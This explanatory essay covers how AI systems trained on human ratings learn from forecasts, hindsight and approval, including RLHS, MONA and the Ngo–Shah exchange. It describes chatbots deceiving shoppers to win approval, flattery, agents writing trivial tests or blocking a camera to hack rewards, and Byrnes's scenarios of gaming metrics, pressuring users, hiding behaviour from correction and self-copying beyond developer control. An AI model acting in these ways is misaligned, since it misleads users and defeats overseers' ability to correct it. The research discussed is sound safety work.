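The high ratings for deferential conversations might not be a mistake. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". In one of their test conversations, it is one in the afternoon and a user with a report due, piles of laundry and nothing to eat asks the assistant to decide for him. One reply tells him to eat at once and then work for 45 minutes. The other also advises eating first, but adds that he knows his situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The reward model scored the first reply higher, and many people would probably still prefer that reply the next day.

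Regret alone doesn't settle which it is. Suppose 200 people ask a chatbot for help with a quarrel with a brother or sister. At random, half of them get a finished message to send, and the other half get questions about what they want to say. They all predict whether they will be glad in a month's time about how they handled it, and a month later the researchers ask them. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

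| | Expect to be glad | Are glad a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Finished message | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Questions | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

People overestimate the message by 20 and underestimate the questions by 15, which is enough to reverse how the two rank. If their predictions had been right, 20 people would still have regretted the message, but approving of it would have been sensible. The comparison needs both groups, because people who got only the message can't tell us whether the questions would have worked out better.

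The researchers could then show these results to new users and ask which kind of help they want. Users who switch to the questions had made a forecast error, but those who still choose the message care about something the table leaves out, such as saving time or not having to think about the quarrel, which is a real preference even if the researchers wouldn't share it.

Some users might foresee the consequences correctly but choose the message only when they are upset. Asking them in advance would help to identify this present bias. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose an optional mode that would let users make such a choice in advance. AI companies would design it to aim at long-term results, such as less regret and steady progress towards a goal, instead of approval of the next reply. Users could choose whether the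 assistant acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and users could overrule it.

Letting users choose makes developers less likely to treat every preference they dislike as an error. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and complained again when it became colder, so a single setting is unlikely to suit everyone. But a user choosing a coach has to predict whether being challenged will help her, and the people who would benefit most may be the least likely to choose one.

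The hardest cases are those where the advice has changed the user's own standards. If a chatbot convinces a user that a quarrel was entirely her brother's fault, she may still be glad a month later that she never apologised. Her approval would then look like a lasting preference, even if it rested on a false belief. To check whether the belief is false, researchers would need evidence beyond her own opinion, such as her brother's account of the quarrel or whether the two are still speaking.

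## Rating after the outcome is known

*Hindsight feedback* is a rating that an evaluator gives after seeing an action's consequences, whether real or simulated. It depends much less on how well people can predict those consequences, but developers first have to simulate them or wait for them to happen.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS*, whose name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, considers a user who talks to a chatbot and then acts on what she has learned. Her *utility* is her discounted return over the following N steps. It can be estimated in two ways:

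- The *foresight value* is the utility the evaluator expects, given what she believes at the end of the conversation.
- The *hindsight value* is the utility that a separate *world model* expects. A world model is a program that predicts what happens next, and this one never sees the conversation.

In both cases, the conversation can change what the user does. It can also change what the evaluator expects to happen, but it doesn't change the world model's predictions.

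Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable set is worth +1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without one 0. The listing doesn't mention the resolution, and only one in five such sets has 8K. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, she puts the chance of 8K at 20%. The expected value of buying is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so she leaves. If the chatbot claims that the set has 8K, she puts the chance at 90%. The expected value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so she buys it.

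| | Honest reply | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the shopper does | Leaves | Buys |
| Foresight value | 0 | +0.8 |
| Hindsight value if the world model puts the chance at 20% | 0 | −0.6 |
| Hindsight value if it puts the chance at 40% | 0 | −0.2 |
| Hindsight value if it puts the chance at 60% | 0 | +0.2 |

On-the-spot ratings reward the false claim more when it is more convincing, so training on them teaches the chatbot to inflate expectations. Hindsight value doesn't rise when the chatbot becomes more persuasive, because the claim doesn't affect the world model.

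The world model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it estimates the chance at 40%, double the true 20%, the honest reply still gets the higher rating. At an estimate of 60%, the false claim gets the higher rating, but nothing the chatbot says can raise the estimate further.

Training can still teach the chatbot to steer users towards products that the world model overrates. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the errors come from a simulator instead of the human forecaster.

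### Training on simulated customers

The method has five steps:

1. The chatbot advises a customer about three products. It has a table of their features, which the customer can't see.
2. The customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. The world model supplies the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature she needs.
4. An evaluator who knows the conversation and the outcome compares two such visits and picks the better one.
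5. Training adjusts the chatbot towards the kind of advice the evaluator preferred.

In the main experiments, one large language model simulated the customers, the outcomes and the evaluator's choices, so no human ratings went into the training. The chatbots were smaller language models. The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each.

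They scored true utility as −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the purchase was suitable, its score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. These are the shopping results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reward model, on-the-spot ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
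| Without a reward model, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| With a reward model, on-the-spot ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| With a reward model, hindsight from a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbots trained on on-the-spot ratings pleased almost everyone but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. In the last row, the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes less accurately, but most of the benefit remained, as the theory predicts. In the restaurant and course tests, on-the-spot training also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight training raised true utility.

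The effects also extended beyond shopping. A chatbot's average accuracy on tests for made-up facts was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after on-the-spot training on shopping alone, and 0.50 after hindsight training.

Rating after the outcome is known can miss that a better option existed. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 model, and she bought it. The outcome looked fine because she got what she needed and the evaluator had learned only about the product she bought. But she had paid $180 too much, and her true utility was 0.81 instead of 1.

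When the researchers revealed the facts about all three products, satisfaction and true utility rose together. But outside a simulation, people rarely find out about the alternatives. The programmers in METR's study had the same problem.

### A test with 200 people

The researchers then let 200 people use the finished chatbots. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate. Half the participants had a chatbot trained on on-the-spot ratings (RLHF), and half had one trained with hindsight (RLHS):

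| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The problem is easy to miss because a company that compared these chatbots by on-the-spot ratings (first row) would have found almost no difference. In ratings given after the outcome was known, the gap was more than a point on a five-point scale, far too large to be due to chance.

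This is good evidence that people's ratings change when they learn what they have bought, and that hindsight training produced a more honest chatbot. It doesn't show what would happen if developers trained on real people's hindsight, because all the training data came from simulated evaluators. In a check on ten scenarios with 30 people each, the simulation's preference matched the majority's every time. That is encouraging, but a simulation that matched the majority only 90% of the time would still get all ten right about 35% of the time.

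The outcome was also unusually easy to simulate. It depended on whether a television had 8K resolution, which was fixed before the customer entered the shop and listed in the chatbot's table. A world model would have no such table for predicting how an essay written in January affects an exam in June.

People who bought nothing received no new information, so they never found out whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. This form of hindsight therefore doesn't remove the hot stove effect.

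### Asking users again

Developers working with real users can wait for the actual consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* proposes collecting one rating when a conversation ends and another after the user has had a chance to act. To try this, the researchers built BITE, a browser extension that detects chatbot conversations on nine topics, including travel, shopping and homework. When the user receives an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows them the old conversation and asks whether they would now rate it differently. It also asks permission to share their browsing history from the time in between.

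Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and obtained both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. The ratings changed often, and mostly for the worse:

| | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

One participant, an estate agent, asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and passed the answer on to colleagues with complete confidence. A colleague then told her the policy had been repealed. A student, by contrast, went on to read several papers and decided that the chatbot's help with a school project had been better than he first thought.

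The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five measures there is up to a 23% chance that at least one would look significant by luck. Clarity fell in all 29 cases where it changed, but the fall was not significant (p = 0.068). The usual approximation gives that p-value when there are only four observations and all of them fall, so the test probably compared people rather than conversations, and the 29 changes may have come from four people.

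An email about travel also doesn't show that the user followed the chatbot's advice, or that the advice caused what happened next. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the advice was, so they couldn't tell whether the second ratings were more accurate or just more critical. Being asked twice may have made people more critical. Nobody has yet trained a model on these ratings. The trial does show that developers can collect delayed ratings in everyday use, at least from volunteers who don't mind the interruptions.

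### Using the result itself as the reward

Developers can also skip the second rating and train on a measured result. This already works well for tasks that a computer can check. The mathematics program AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to identify the valid ones. Because a valid proof stays valid, the checker's immediate result is also the final one.

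Silver and Sutton want to extend this to everyday life with what they call *grounded rewards*, signals that come from an action's effects. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor could learn from exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence, whereas an expert who approves of the recipe after reading it is predicting one.

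No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest two levels of learning. At the lower level, the agent tries to raise a combination of measurements that suits the user's goal. At the upper level, it adjusts that combination based on how satisfied the user is. If an assistant raised a user's step count but left her exhausted, it would respond to her complaints by giving more weight to sleep. A little human feedback could then guide much more learning from results.

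Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that a capable agent would raise the measurements without doing what the user wanted. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. If her satisfaction is part of the reward, it could pressure her into saying she is satisfied. Byrnes argues that adjusting how the measurements are combined into a reward doesn't help if every available combination leads to behaviour like this.

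Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a faulty reward by trial and error, as people do when they notice employees gaming a target. Silver and Sutton also say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. Byrnes agrees that this approach works today, with developers training an agent, seeing it misbehave, changing the reward and trying again. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and avoid it by hiding its behaviour.

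So they disagree mainly about whether people will notice problems in time. Byrnes's prediction is about systems much more capable than those of 2025 and is hard to test in advance. But his paint shaker example doesn't depend on that prediction, since even a simple agent can learn to exploit a faulty measurement. In an experiment described in the next section, approval based on outcomes brought back *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in ways the designers didn't intend.

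The upper level also brings back the original problem. If the user reports her satisfaction before the consequences are known, she is giving an on-the-spot rating, and her forecast errors will determine which measurements count.

### When a result stands in for a later one

A measurement can mislead even if nobody games it. A developer who rewards a high step count is also relying on a forecast, that steps will lead to fitness.

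Software shows how far apart a near result and a later one can be. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers and counted *commits*, the saved changes that make up day-to-day coding. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The gains shrank at each later stage:

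| What the researchers measured | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Commits | +180% |
| Projects | +50% |
| Releases | +30% |
| Total use of apps, in four app marketplaces | No increase |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Software passes through several stages before anyone can use it, and speeding up one stage achieves little if the others still depend on people.

An evaluator who judged the tools by commits would overestimate their effect on releases by a factor of six. Commits are a convenient reward because they appear within hours, but an agent trained on that reward would learn to produce commits. Rewarding releases would be better, although the app marketplaces gained new apps without any increase in total use. Total use is also an incomplete measure of the benefit to users. People have limited time for apps, so it could stay flat even if users benefited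 from better apps replacing worse ones.

A later result is usually closer to what people care about, but it takes longer to arrive and depends on more things besides the action. Developers therefore have to choose which result to measure, and to do so they must judge which early results predict the later ones.

### Luck and outcome bias

Hindsight can also make a good decision look bad. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge learns nothing new about the decision from the result.

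In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people about a man who could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel would settle the gamble, so no further information could have helped him decide. On a scale from −30 to 30, people gave his decision to gamble an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, the average was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

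They found the same bias in medical decisions. In one case, a man with heart disease could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision to operate higher when he survived than when he died. When the researchers asked eight students whether the outcome should count, seven said it shouldn't, but those seven still showed the bias.

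That experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692. Each participant saw only one outcome. The decision was made by either the patient or his physician, and success raised the average rating by 0.77 standard deviations for one and 1.1 for the other. Among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count, success still raised it by 0.64 standard deviations.

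Judging a decision by its outcome is unfair to a surgeon, but it may do less harm in training. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are reasonable evidence when the decision maker knows more than the judge or has a motive to deceive, and when there are many similar decisions to learn from. All three can be true of an AI system. If evaluators score thousands of similar decisions by their results, good and bad luck average out, and the average score approaches the action value.

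Averaging works for scores but can fail for comparisons. Suppose a shortcut saves an hour 95% of the time and loses 100 hours the other 5%, for an average loss of about four hours. An evaluator compares it with the ordinary method after seeing both results. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with one point per hour, she picks the shortcut 73% of the time when it went well and practically never when it went badly. Overall she picks it in 0.95 × 73% ≈ 69% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices, given the actions but not the results, will rate the shortcut about 0.8 hours better than the ordinary method. This error occurs even though she knew the results every time, because her choices don't record how bad the rare disaster was.

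Scores given after the outcome is known would reveal the disaster only if one had happened. After 20 uses of the shortcut, there is still a 36% chance that nothing has gone wrong. Simulation has an advantage because a world model can generate hundreds of possible futures for one action and show the evaluator the average. This works only if the model includes the disaster at roughly the right frequency.

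### Uncertain causes and long delays

A rater who knows the outcome may still not know what caused it. A shopper can tell why her television lacks 8K resolution, but a student who does badly on an exam in June can't tell whether to blame the essay a chatbot wrote for her in January, because her teacher, her health and the exam questions also affected her result. If she blames the wrong thing, as the beer game players did, her hindsight rating will contain a new error.

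Developers could in principle solve this by randomly giving some students finished essays and others questions, then comparing the groups' results. But they would need a lot of students. At the Air Force Academy, a whole course with a better calculus professor raised results by only about 5% of a standard deviation. An experiment needs about 6,300 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the effect of a single reply is probably smaller. Developers could make up for this by pooling many similar replies. Large chatbot companies have enough users to try this, but they would also have to obtain the exam results.

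*RLHS* includes a formula for how much an evaluator can still miss after waiting. If she sees the first N steps after the conversation, and the reward for each step lies between a minimum and a maximum, the difference she observes between two systems is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ).

Suppose each step is a month that brings between 0 and 1 point:

| | Most that could be missed without waiting | After one year | After two years |
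|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 9 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| γ = 0.99 | 99 | 88 | 78 |

Waiting two years before rating removes most of the uncertainty for a rater who discounts the future heavily, but only about a fifth for one who cares about the distant future. The uncertainty that remains is an upper limit, because in many cases the effects will fade much sooner, but a rater can't know that without a forecast.

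Silver and Sutton think the time needed to observe outcomes could usefully limit how fast AI improves itself. A new drug, for example, needs lengthy trials even if an AI designed it. But waiting for outcomes is harder for a developer who has to choose between two versions of a chatbot this month, which is a strong reason to rely on ratings that are available now.

### Outcomes that nobody can rate

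Some outcomes prevent the people affected from rating them. Suppose a hospital trains an AI adviser on ratings that patients give a year after a heart operation, and the operation kills 8% of patients. Only survivors can give ratings, so the adviser learns that the operation is safe. Measured results from hospital records are better than ratings in this case because they include the deaths.

Other consequences appear only after everyone involved has died. A person who asks an AI system where to store nuclear waste, or which trees to plant for timber in 120 years, won't live to say whether the advice was good. Developers could simulate the later effects, but they couldn't check the simulation against the real outcome.

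A low rating also comes too late if people can't recover from the first mistake, because the rating only teaches the system not to repeat it. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that copies itself outside its developers' control. Even the lowest possible rating afterwards would not bring the copy back within their reach. To prevent this, someone has to recognise that the plan is bad before the agent carries it out.

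## Rating in advance, with better forecasts

To stop a bad plan before it does harm, people have to judge it before it produces results. In *approval feedback*, an evaluator rates a single action by how good she expects its long-run effects to be. A system trained on these ratings learns plans that looked good to a person in advance, and it isn't rewarded for tricks that nobody foresaw. But the ratings depend entirely on the evaluator's forecasts, so her errors enter the training data unless someone helps her predict better.

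### Why somebody has to forecast

In 2014, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments with short clips, described *approval-directed agents*, which do whatever their overseer would rate most highly instead of pursuing goals of their own. In an essay on designing rewards, he explained why the rating has to include a forecast. An assistant that helps with basic science today may improve cancer treatment decades from now. In principle, an agent could learn to do this from a reward for human happiness, but nobody can train an agent on courses of action that last 40 years. Christiano saw no real alternative to having the overseer predict an action's consequences, judge how good they would be, and include both in the reward. He accepted that the overseer's long-term judgment would then limit the agent's.

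He recommended comparisons as a way to reduce some errors. An overseer who wants to know whether a cup of coffee is good for Alice could estimate how happy Alice will be in a year with the coffee and without it, then subtract. If each estimate is typically off by one point on a ten-point scale, and the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by 1.4 points, far more than the coffee could change Alice's happiness. If the overseer instead estimates the difference directly, her error is likely to be small, because she knows the effect is small. Comparisons don't help people who are wrong about the difference itself. The developers in METR's study directly estimated how much time AI had saved them, and they were still wrong.

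### The exchange between Ngo and Shah

An agent trained on approval maximises only its next rating, so its discount factor, γ, is 0. Researchers call this *myopic training*. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes the evaluator's job much harder and has no clear safety benefit, while Rohin Shah defended it.

Ngo argues, plausibly, that rating actions in advance is harder than rating their outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people only have to recognise a good outcome, and the agent works out which of its actions led there. AlphaGo needed only a rule for who had won. Ngo thought that if people had had to understand the advantages of each move before rating it, the program would have arrived years or decades later. Similarly, when an agent sends an email, an evaluator who gives rewards can wait for the reply before rating the agent, but one who gives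 approval has to guess immediately how the recipient will react.

His case against the safety benefit is partly mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. An ordinary, far-sighted agent that receives the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in s′)

has the same best policy as a myopic agent that maximises M. We can check this with the young apple tree from the first section. If the gardener's approvals equal the true action values at γ = 0.9, the conversion gives:

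| | Approval in year 1 | Highest approval in year 2 | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the blossom | 13.5 | 15 | 13.5 − 0.9 × 15 = 0 |
| Leave it | 10.65 | 8.5 | 10.65 − 0.9 × 8.5 = 3 |

The last column equals the first year's harvest. An agent has to consider later years to do well on either signal, so Ngo saw no reason why myopic training should produce an agent that thinks only about the present. Shah agreed on this point.

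The conversion is correct, but it carries over the evaluator's mistakes. The neighbour who thinks stripping only removes the first crop gives it an approval of 7.65. If he sees the tree next spring and correctly values it at 15, the formula gives stripping a reward of 7.65 − 13.5 = −5.85, and a far-sighted agent will leave the blossom on. We therefore can't use the formula to determine which kind of feedback people give more accurately. Ngo also noted that the two kinds of training can differ sharply if the agent can interfere with its own ratings. Ordinary training then gives the agent a reason to work towards being able to raise them, while myopic training mostly doesn't.

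Shah replied that someone has to predict the long-run effects, because nobody can wait 100 years to rate one action. He would rather have people do it, perhaps with the agent's help, than trust the agent to choose what people would consider good. He also argued that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, but small errors in approval probably won't. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent learned to go round in circles because the automatic score rewarded it, but a person asked to approve each action would have refused to approve the circling. Shah conceded that a person handing out rewards might also have prevented this, but he thought people were better at giving approval.

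The earlier loss bound doesn't settle the argument about small errors, because it gives the same limit whether e is the largest error in the approvals or in the rewards for single steps. Shah's argument is stronger if we consider where the errors occur. A simple reward is often accurate in ordinary situations but very wrong in a few strange ones, and a far-sighted agent will take many steps to reach those. With approval, someone has to endorse each of those steps. This protects people from plans they find pointless or bizarre, but not from plans whose results they foresee and misjudge.

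Ngo illustrated that weakness with an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To rate the first paragraph, the evaluator imagines the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. The imagined propaganda influences her, and she approves the paragraph that leads to it. Ngo argued that if she can't imagine the book in enough detail to be influenced, she also can't judge an agent that builds a rocket, because she would have to know months in advance which bolts the rocket will need.

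Shah is right about consequences that take decades to arrive, because evaluators can't wait that long, but Ngo is right about the email, where waiting a day is easy and improves the rating. They also discussed a compromise in which the evaluator watches a whole course of action and then approves or rejects each step. Ngo thought this would remove some of the difficulty but make manipulation easier again.

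### Approval as a training method

Shah later became the senior author of MONA, the method by Farquhar and colleagues whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods choose the action with the highest value of:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval

Approval here is the evaluator's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, and it must not depend on the action's results. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns an undeserved high score through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. Because later rewards don't count towards earlier actions, the agent gains nothing from a step that sets up a later hack unless the evaluator already approves of that step.

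Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best policy if approval exactly reflects the best possible future after each action. A more realistic result assumes that the evaluator rates each action by how well she would do if she took over afterwards. If her ratings are right, the agent does at least as well as she would. Suppose she could earn 10 points from the current position, and the agent proposes a move she would never have thought of, which leads to a position where she could earn 12. She can recognise the improvement without knowing the best plan, so she approves the move and the agent makes it.

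### An agent that writes its own tests

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve short programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then the program. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for whether they were valid and correct, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

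An agent can exploit this by writing tests that are correct but trivial. If the task is to count something in a list, it can write tests whose answer is always zero, and then a program that always returns zero. An example with invented scores shows why the two methods treat this differently:

| | Tests | Program | Total, which ordinary training maximises | First step, which MONA considers alone |
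|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.08 + 1.0 = 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training taught the agent to write trivial tests. The agent earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests that it never saw. Agents trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times and used the same scores to train both, so extra supervision can't explain the difference. Both kinds of agent tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

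The result depends on which tests get higher approval scores. In Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the researchers, said that the model scoring the tests probably also rewarded comprehensiveness, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this was the main reason MONA avoided trivial tests. If the scores in the table were 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.95 for trivial ones, MONA would teach the agent to write trivial tests.

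The setting was also artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this probably affected what the model learned.

### Noisy forecasts and longer plans

Farquhar and colleagues tested inaccurate approval in a small grid world. An agent has up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the task ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then put both boxes in the hole for 2 points.

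The researchers calculated a perfect forecast of how well an agent behaving as intended would do from each position. They used this forecast as the approval, then added random errors of various sizes. They also varied the *planning horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent maximised its reward. Pure MONA has a horizon of one step, and ordinary reinforcement learning has the full 50.

With perfect approval, an agent with a one-step horizon put a single box in the hole as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few steps and eventually from nearly all of them. With noisy approval, agents with short horizons often failed the task, but a longer horizon let them compensate for the errors. Lindner told Filan that with noise, a horizon of roughly five to 15 steps still gave good behaviour. Larger errors raised the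 lower end of this range, because the agent needed to look further ahead to succeed, but left the upper end about the same, because blocking the camera became worthwhile at about the same horizon as before.

An agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it blocked the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval did.

Lindner was surprised at how little harm the noise did. But he called random noise a fairly benign error and thought systematic bias might do more harm. An evaluator who always mistook a box in front of the camera for progress could teach even a one-step agent to put a box there. Lindner hopes people will correct their biases when someone points them out. Elfie's trial and the research on exponential growth give mixed evidence for that.

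A shorter horizon doesn't guarantee safer behaviour either. Suppose one path brings 1, −10 and then 100 points, and another brings −1, 10 and then −100. An agent that looks one or three steps ahead takes the first path, but one that looks two steps ahead takes the second and ends up with −91 points. Farquhar and colleagues use a similar case to show that a short-sighted agent can do well, or find a trick, by accident. They argue that such accidents are less dangerous than a deliberate search for tricks.

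### Learning to predict approval

People can't rate millions of actions, so a model would have to supply most of the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect forecast in the grid world with two simple statistical models. One predicted how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to be part of the camera trick. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

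| | Tricked the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released. In the third row, the agent never used the trick, but it rarely completed the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the 0% isn't good evidence of safety. Longer training might have improved its performance or brought the trick back.

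*Agentic In-Context Learning (2026)* gives a condition that such a model has to meet. An agent that maximises scores for individual steps is sure to get the best final outcome only if an action with a worse outcome never gets the top score, even in a tie, since the agent might then choose the worse action. Approval can therefore be inaccurate and still work, as long as the best action scores highest. The paper also warns that a score based only on the latest event can miss earlier evidence that changes what an action is worth.

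### What approval can't fix

An AI trained with MONA misses good strategies that people can't foresee, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues said this loss was worth accepting when measurements of success are unreliable and a hidden failure would be serious. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

Nobody yet knows how much rating actions in advance reduces performance. Lindner is optimistic, because he often recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have come up with. Filan suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far the program could surpass the amateur.

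MONA also doesn't stop an agent from earning undeserved approval in a single step. A chatbot can flatter a user in one reply, with no earlier preparation for MONA to discourage. Lindner pointed out that RLHF, as developers usually apply it to chatbots, is in a sense already MONA, because it maximises the rating of one reply at a time. The flattering update to GPT-4o therefore also shows what can go wrong with approval feedback when people approve single replies and nobody corrects their forecasts.

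MONA also doesn't correct honest mistakes. An evaluator who wrongly prefers the quick patch to the thorough repair will teach the agent to choose the patch, whatever the training method's planning horizon. Hindsight feedback would correct her mistake once the new faults appeared. But Farquhar and colleagues think hindsight of the kind used in *RLHS* encourages multi-step tricks, so they still prefer foresight for very capable future systems and would deal with flattery by other means.

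Developers also have to decide how much the agent does between ratings. Shorter steps are easier to judge but require more ratings. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. For a research task, someone might check after an hour of work whether the approach is sensible, instead of waiting a day to check the result.

### Between foresight and hindsight

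Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The evaluator predicts how she would finish the task herself | She rejects plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | She rejects plans whose value she can't see |
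| A stronger predictor, such as a research team, advises her | The predictor may not tell her about a trick it has noticed |
| She finishes the task in a simulation | The agent may nudge her into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Any trick that works in the simulation earns approval |
| She waits for the real result | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

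They expect the second option to be right in many cases. In one of their experiments, approval based on the outcomes of simulated continuations brought reward hacking back, even though the agent still maximised only its next rating.

Filan worries most about an evaluator who knows a moderate amount, enough to predict that a step will lead to a high score but not to see the trick behind it, because she will approve the step. An evaluator who knew less would give the step no credit for the future score, and one who saw the trick would refuse. In his example, an AI system sets up a company, and a simple forecast might show that the company will make a profit but not that it will do so dishonestly. Lindner thinks cases like this are rare when a person imagines the future herself, but agrees that a more powerful predictor could cause them.

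### Finding flaws and predicting effects

Shah's defence of approval assumed that evaluators would have help. He expected a person working with AI assistants to be more capable than the agent in training. There are several ways to provide such help:

- In *critique*, an AI model lists the faults it finds in an answer.
- In *debate*, two models argue for opposite sides, and a person decides who is right.
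- In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants to answer. Developers then train a new assistant on the combined result and repeat the process.

All three are most useful when the evaluator can check the assistants' claims. If a critic flags a date in the essay for the student as wrong, she can look up the date in a minute. A critic that pointed to the right paragraph might also have helped the readers who had only three minutes to judge answers about a long passage.

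In January, though, nobody can check a claim about the exam in June. If one debater says the finished essay will weaken the student's writing and the other says it will serve as a useful model, the evaluator can compare their arguments but can't look up the answer. Ngo expected debates about actions to benefit greatly if the judge could refer to later outcomes. Without those outcomes, the more persuasive debater may win.

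AI assistants don't necessarily have better foresight than people. The AI judges that rated the household agent gave it less credit for walking to the microwave before they saw the whole run than after. AI judges also miss flaws that are already there, and one often preferred a revision that hadn't fixed the user's problem. So developers should test separately how well an assistant finds errors in an answer and how well it predicts what the answer will lead to, since skill at the first is weak evidence of skill at the second.

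Splitting a forecast into parts can help an evaluator notice what she has left out. To judge the finished essay, she could ask how likely the student is to hand it in unchanged, how many similar requests will follow, how much practice each one replaces, and how much each hour of practice improves an exam result. She can answer some of these questions from experience. But errors in the same direction compound: if four factors are each 20% too high, their product is about 2.1 times the true value (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). And the effect of practice on exam results is as hard to know as before, unless someone has measured it.

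### Forecasters that learn from results

An AI forecaster could learn from the results of earlier actions and then rate new ones without waiting for their outcomes. For example, developers could record its predictions for this year's students, compare them with the students' exam results in June, and correct the forecaster before it rates replies to next year's students. This would also build up a track record, which most evaluators lack. Some students would still need to receive the alternative reply, or the forecaster would learn nothing about it.

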